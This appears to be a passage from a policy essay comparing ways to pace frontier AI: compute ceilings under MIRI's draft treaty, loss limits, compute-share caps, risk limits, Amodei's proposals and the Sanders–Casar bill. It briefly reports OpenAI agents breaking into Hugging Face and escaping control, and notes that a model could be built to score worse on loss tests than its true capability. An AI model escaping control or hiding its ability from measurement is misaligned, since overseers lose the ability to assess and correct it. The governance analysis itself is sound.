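Incomplete inspection matters far more with a limit of 10^24 FLOP than with one of 10^27. Suppose inspectors account for 99.9% of the million AI chips in a country. The missing 1,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but would need 32 years for one of 10^27. Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes a high inspection rate plausible. He also warns that the absolute number of chips outside the system is what counts, however small their share.

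The cost argument weakens in the same way. A secret, illegal run at 10^27 would cost $700 million at 2024 prices, while one at 10^24 would cost less than many companies spend on office rent. Far more developers could afford the smaller run, so the bottom row of the table is closer to the situation under MIRI's ceiling and the top row to that under Aguirre's.

This comparison is too harsh on the low ceiling in one respect, because a small breach of it would do little harm. Developers have trained many models above 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe, and another at 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be unlikely to change that. A cheat would have to exceed the limit a hundredfold or more to reach untested levels of compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 11,700 chips and 16 megawatts, which is much harder to conceal than a small breach. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, close to the compute that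 leading models are thought to use already, the first serious breach would reach untested levels.

MIRI's ceiling can therefore work despite some cheating, but only while dangerous models need far more compute than the ceiling allows. Distillation and better post-training reduce the compute that any developer needs, including one who cheats. If these techniques cut the compute for a dangerous model from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25, inspectors would have to find 1,170 hidden chips instead of 11,700.

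## How proposed ceilings try to repair these failures

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict training methods as well as training compute, partly so that cheating doesn't come to require fewer chips. Other groups have dropped the fixed number of operations and would instead limit how AI companies divide up their computing power, how capable their models become, or how much risk they may impose on everyone else. Most of these designs fix a fault in a plain compute ceiling, but they also require inspectors to judge things that are harder to determine than a count of operations.

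### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues close some of the gaps in counting compute. They count 16-bit-equivalent operations or the operations a developer actually performs, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Their definition of training covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

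The proposed treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training because, by the proposal's estimate, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The parameters of many of these models are public, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can stop people from retraining them on a large scale. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is six times the limit and a fifth of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the base model. Fine-tuning the same base model with 1% of its original compute would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP and could stay legal if inspectors approved it.

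Supervision starts at 10^22 FLOP, about a week of training on 16 H100 chips. Before such a run, the developer must show the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only methods on a whitelist. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if it sees worrying abilities.

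People would therefore have a chance to correct a mistake while a model is still in training, which a ceiling alone doesn't offer. The whitelist covers methods of generating data, so the technical body could also keep distillation off it. However, developers need no approval below 10^22 FLOP, and one of them might try to retrain an old model in many small steps.

The American benzene rule has a similar tier. Once exposure reaches the action level, which is half the limit, an employer has to keep measuring it and offer medical checks to workers who are regularly exposed. MIRI's tier is stricter, because it starts at a hundredth of the limit and requires permission. It is also meant to find out whether the unit has changed, which an action level for benzene doesn't need to do.

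The technical body would test models from the monitored band and compare the results over time. Suppose a model needs 9 × 10^22 FLOP of training to pass a set of tests in the first year, and another needs only 10^22 two years later. Training methods would then have become nine times as efficient, or about three times as efficient each year, so the technical body could cut the ceiling ninefold, from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

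Scher and colleagues claim only that this would keep the technical body "(somewhat) up to date", and the approach has two limits. First, a developer who discovers a better method in secret has no reason to use it in front of inspectors, who would treat an unlisted method as evidence of illegal research. The band would therefore mostly reveal gains from permitted sources, such as cleaner data. Second, small runs can understate a method's value. If the saving grows with the fifth root of compute, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 9 at 10^22 FLOP would cut it by a factor of about 57 in an illegal run at 10^26 FLOP.

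For this reason the draft also restricts research. According to MIRI, the restrictions would cover methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute they need by a large amount. They would also cover more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading a training run across many sites. The technical body could prohibit a line of research or allow it under supervision, and governments would check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections.

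If the bans worked, a FLOP would keep yielding roughly the same capability, and the ceiling would again be stable, as a limit on milligrams of benzene is by nature. But a single leaked invention could badly weaken it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at the ordinary threefold gain per year. Gradual gains would at least give warning. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could misuse powers to track researchers and monitor training. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian control, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence would have unrivalled power.

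### Ceilings that fall

The technical body's director could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore restore the old ceiling by refusing to agree. Because methods would keep improving during a deadlock, the old ceiling would become less strict in practice.

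A treaty could instead lower the ceiling on a fixed schedule, say by a factor of three each year. If the parties deadlocked, the ceiling would keep falling, and whoever wanted to stop it would need the other side's consent. Toxicologists similarly tend to choose a stricter limit when evidence is missing.

The drawback is that whoever sets the schedule has to predict how fast methods will improve. If they improve sixfold a year under a ceiling that falls threefold, the ceiling will permit eight times as much effective compute after three years as at the start. If they improve only 1.5-fold a year, it will permit an eighth as much, and the treaty will have banned systems that it was meant to allow.

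The pace can also change abruptly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, analysed figures OpenAI published in November 2026 on the pre-training loss of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The fall reflects both larger training runs and better methods, so it doesn't directly give the yearly efficiency gain. But a treaty body that had based its schedule on the earlier trend would have had to rewrite it within months.

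### Limits on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released those figures to support another kind of limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that developers agree not to go below a set level of loss until researchers reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on the next level. Better methods lower the loss just as extra compute does, so the limit would not need adjusting whenever someone found a more efficient way to pre-train a model.

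Pachocki also matches levels of loss to abilities, which is closer to a dose–response relation than anything available for FLOP. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects new "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. At the recent pace, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

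OpenAI matched the abilities to the levels after training the models, so the series doesn't predict what the next level will bring. It also leaves out post-training, as Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though they came nearly three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in that time, including its reasoning models.

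In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He values loss for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but he notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and he thinks a complete system would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. Companies would also need a common test, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026), Microsoft's AI chief says different developers' scores are not directly comparable, and Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

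Developers could also make a model look weaker than it is. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy, gives the hypothetical example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI, and that it might serve as one part of a larger system.

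### Limits on how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project's proposals start from a company's total computing power. After more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., August 2026) set out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

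A milder option would require, for example, that at least 70% of compute go to customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published the code and results of projects in the safety share, with few exceptions, rather than decide whether each project was really about safety. A company would gain little by labeling capability research as safety work if its rivals could read it, though any it did publish this way would help those rivals too. The government would measure the capability of the leading models, partly with private tests, and adjust both minimums accordingly.

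Another option is to restrict which models companies use to automate their own research. For example, a company might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would give people more time to discover that a model was untrustworthy before it helped build its successor.

By November the group had developed the idea of compute shares into a more detailed plan. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would verify. Their example company devotes about 66% of its compute to improving capabilities and 19% to serving customers. Under a cap, it would shift compute from capability research to serving customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse.

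Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by roughly a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress accelerates sharply. The estimate depends on the starting date, on companies reporting honestly, and on how much research slows when it has less compute. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement, such as MIRI's.

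A rough calculation suggests that a year is plausible but may be optimistic. Going from 66% to 15% cuts compute for capability research by a factor of 4.4. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning projected for AI as a whole, the cut returns its research compute to the level of about 13 months earlier. By the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into months, the same cut is a setback of only about seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) supports such limits on similar grounds, arguing that each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so American companies could give up a large share and lose less of their lead than people expect.

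A share cap covers the experiments, post-training and data generation that developers would turn to under a ceiling on single training runs, so it leaves them fewer ways to adapt. But the amount of compute it allows grows with the company's total. After 13 months of fourfold growth, 15% of the company's compute would be as much as 66% had been at the start.

The plan also relies on separating capability research from other work, a distinction that Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In the web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worry most about companies that mislabel such work or run it on outside computers. They argue that the basic method is too weak against companies determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about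 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

One proposed check requires each report to describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability share, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a disguised project took 10% of that compute, a report would have about a 96% chance of including it. If it took 1%, the chance would be 26% in any one report, but it would almost certainly appear during a year of fortnightly reports. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was disguised.

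### Limits on risk

Lifland and colleagues regard all of these as imperfect substitutes for limiting risk itself, which they would prefer in the long run. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would set a limit, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose a safer method even if it needed ten times as much compute, and they could advance faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

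The example figure of 1% a month is less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at that level would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year. If five companies did so independently, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 45%. Their risks would probably overlap, so the chance might be lower, but no other industry's regulator tolerates a risk close to that high.

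A risk limit restricts expected harm, which compute affects only indirectly, and it automatically accounts for better methods. But it does not supply the missing data. Two assessors could estimate the same company's risk at 0.1% and 5%, and no record of past catastrophes would show which estimate was more accurate. Lifland and colleagues say this subjectivity makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

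### Amodei's outline

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that combines limits on risk and capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) summarises Amodei's proposals, which would apply only to the leading companies. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, instead of waiting until its release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could block a training run, a release or internal use. Amodei prefers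 capability thresholds to compute caps. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and a model could not pass one unless safeguards had improved correspondingly. He gives no values for the thresholds.

He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that these waits are "too fast" and would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

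How much the wait would matter depends on how fast AI research is already moving. Researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime, so if the new one makes them s times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next model by

delay = w × (1 − 1/s).

If the new model doubles their speed and they would need 180 days to build its successor, a 90-day wait adds 45 days. If it makes them ten times as fast and they would need only 10 days, the wait adds 81 days, so the successor takes 91 days instead of 10. The rule would therefore do little to slow the present pace, which supports Yoon's objection, but it would slow a runaway process considerably. This assumes that the agency can tell when a model is capable enough for the rule to apply.

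Anthropic has begun a weaker version itself. It postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and The National reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety or security by January. It also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the wait.

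Legal duties would help with this, but only if the regulator could enforce them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thezvi worries that a company could satisfy a risk-assessment rule on paper while evading its substance, and that outside tests achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could give companies "a stamp of approval" for carrying on dangerously.

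### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control".

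Those descriptions imply different tests. A system might outperform people at every intellectual task and still obey them, or escape their control while being worse than people at many tasks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped control without being superintelligent. Inspectors could not apply either test to a model that doesn't exist yet. To enforce the temporary pause, they would also need to know where "advanced" development begins.

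MIRI's draft shows one way to make a ban on superintelligence enforceable. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, but the draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector only has to prove that a developer exceeded the limit, so in practice the ban is enforced by counting the operations used in training.

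### When inspectors can check

Limits that are closer to the harm are generally harder to check early.

| Limit on | When inspectors can check it | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run, from the plan and the available chips | Which operations count |
| Pre-training loss | By forecast before the run, by measurement during it | Which text to use as the test |
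| Share of compute for capability research | After each reporting period | Which work improves capabilities |
| Capability | Once there is a partly trained model to test | Whether the tests reveal its full ability |
| Existential risk | Whenever assessors make an estimate | The probability of an unprecedented event |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they chose compute as an "available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A regulator enforcing Amodei's thresholds could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run when the model got close to a threshold. That would work for abilities that grow gradually and show up in tests. If an ability appeared suddenly, or only after post-training, the dangerous model would already exist when the regulator discovered the ability.

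Rival countries would also find the other limits harder to verify. China would need to see American companies' research to check a share of compute or a risk estimate, but it could count their chips without learning much about their methods.

A regulator can use more than one kind of limit. MIRI's draft uses compute to decide which runs are illegal and which need approval, and capability tests to decide whether an approved run may continue. Combining them makes sense because a compute limit can stop the largest runs before they start, while tests can catch some of the smaller models that turn out to be more capable than expected.

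### What carries over from dose limits

Tiers are the easiest part of dose limits to apply to training compute, because inspectors can demand more evidence as a training run approaches a limit even if they don't know exactly where the danger lies. The NRC's graded approach, its proposed replacement for ALARA, works on the same principle.

Safety margins carry over less well, because a compute margin lasts only if methods stop improving or the ceiling falls. A cap on the audited share of compute used for capability research may allow a more conventional margin. If auditors know that reports can understate this research by up to 6% of all compute, a government that wants to keep the true share below 15% can set the legal cap at 9%. The margin would be based on a measured error, as an uncertainty factor should be, but it would cover only reporting errors, not ignorance about how much research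 is safe.

Compute ceilings need regular review much more often than radiation limits do. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years, which is too slow for a ceiling that algorithmic progress weakens every year. The technical body would therefore have to revise the ceiling between conferences, with the consent of both governments.

A duty to stay as far below the limit as is reasonable could backfire if it applied to compute. Reducing radiation doses lowers the risk to workers, but a developer told to use as little compute as reasonably achievable would look for more efficient training methods, which would let everyone build more capable models under the same ceiling. The duty would make more sense if it applied to capability. A company that wanted a model to read medical scans would then have to train one that could do little else.
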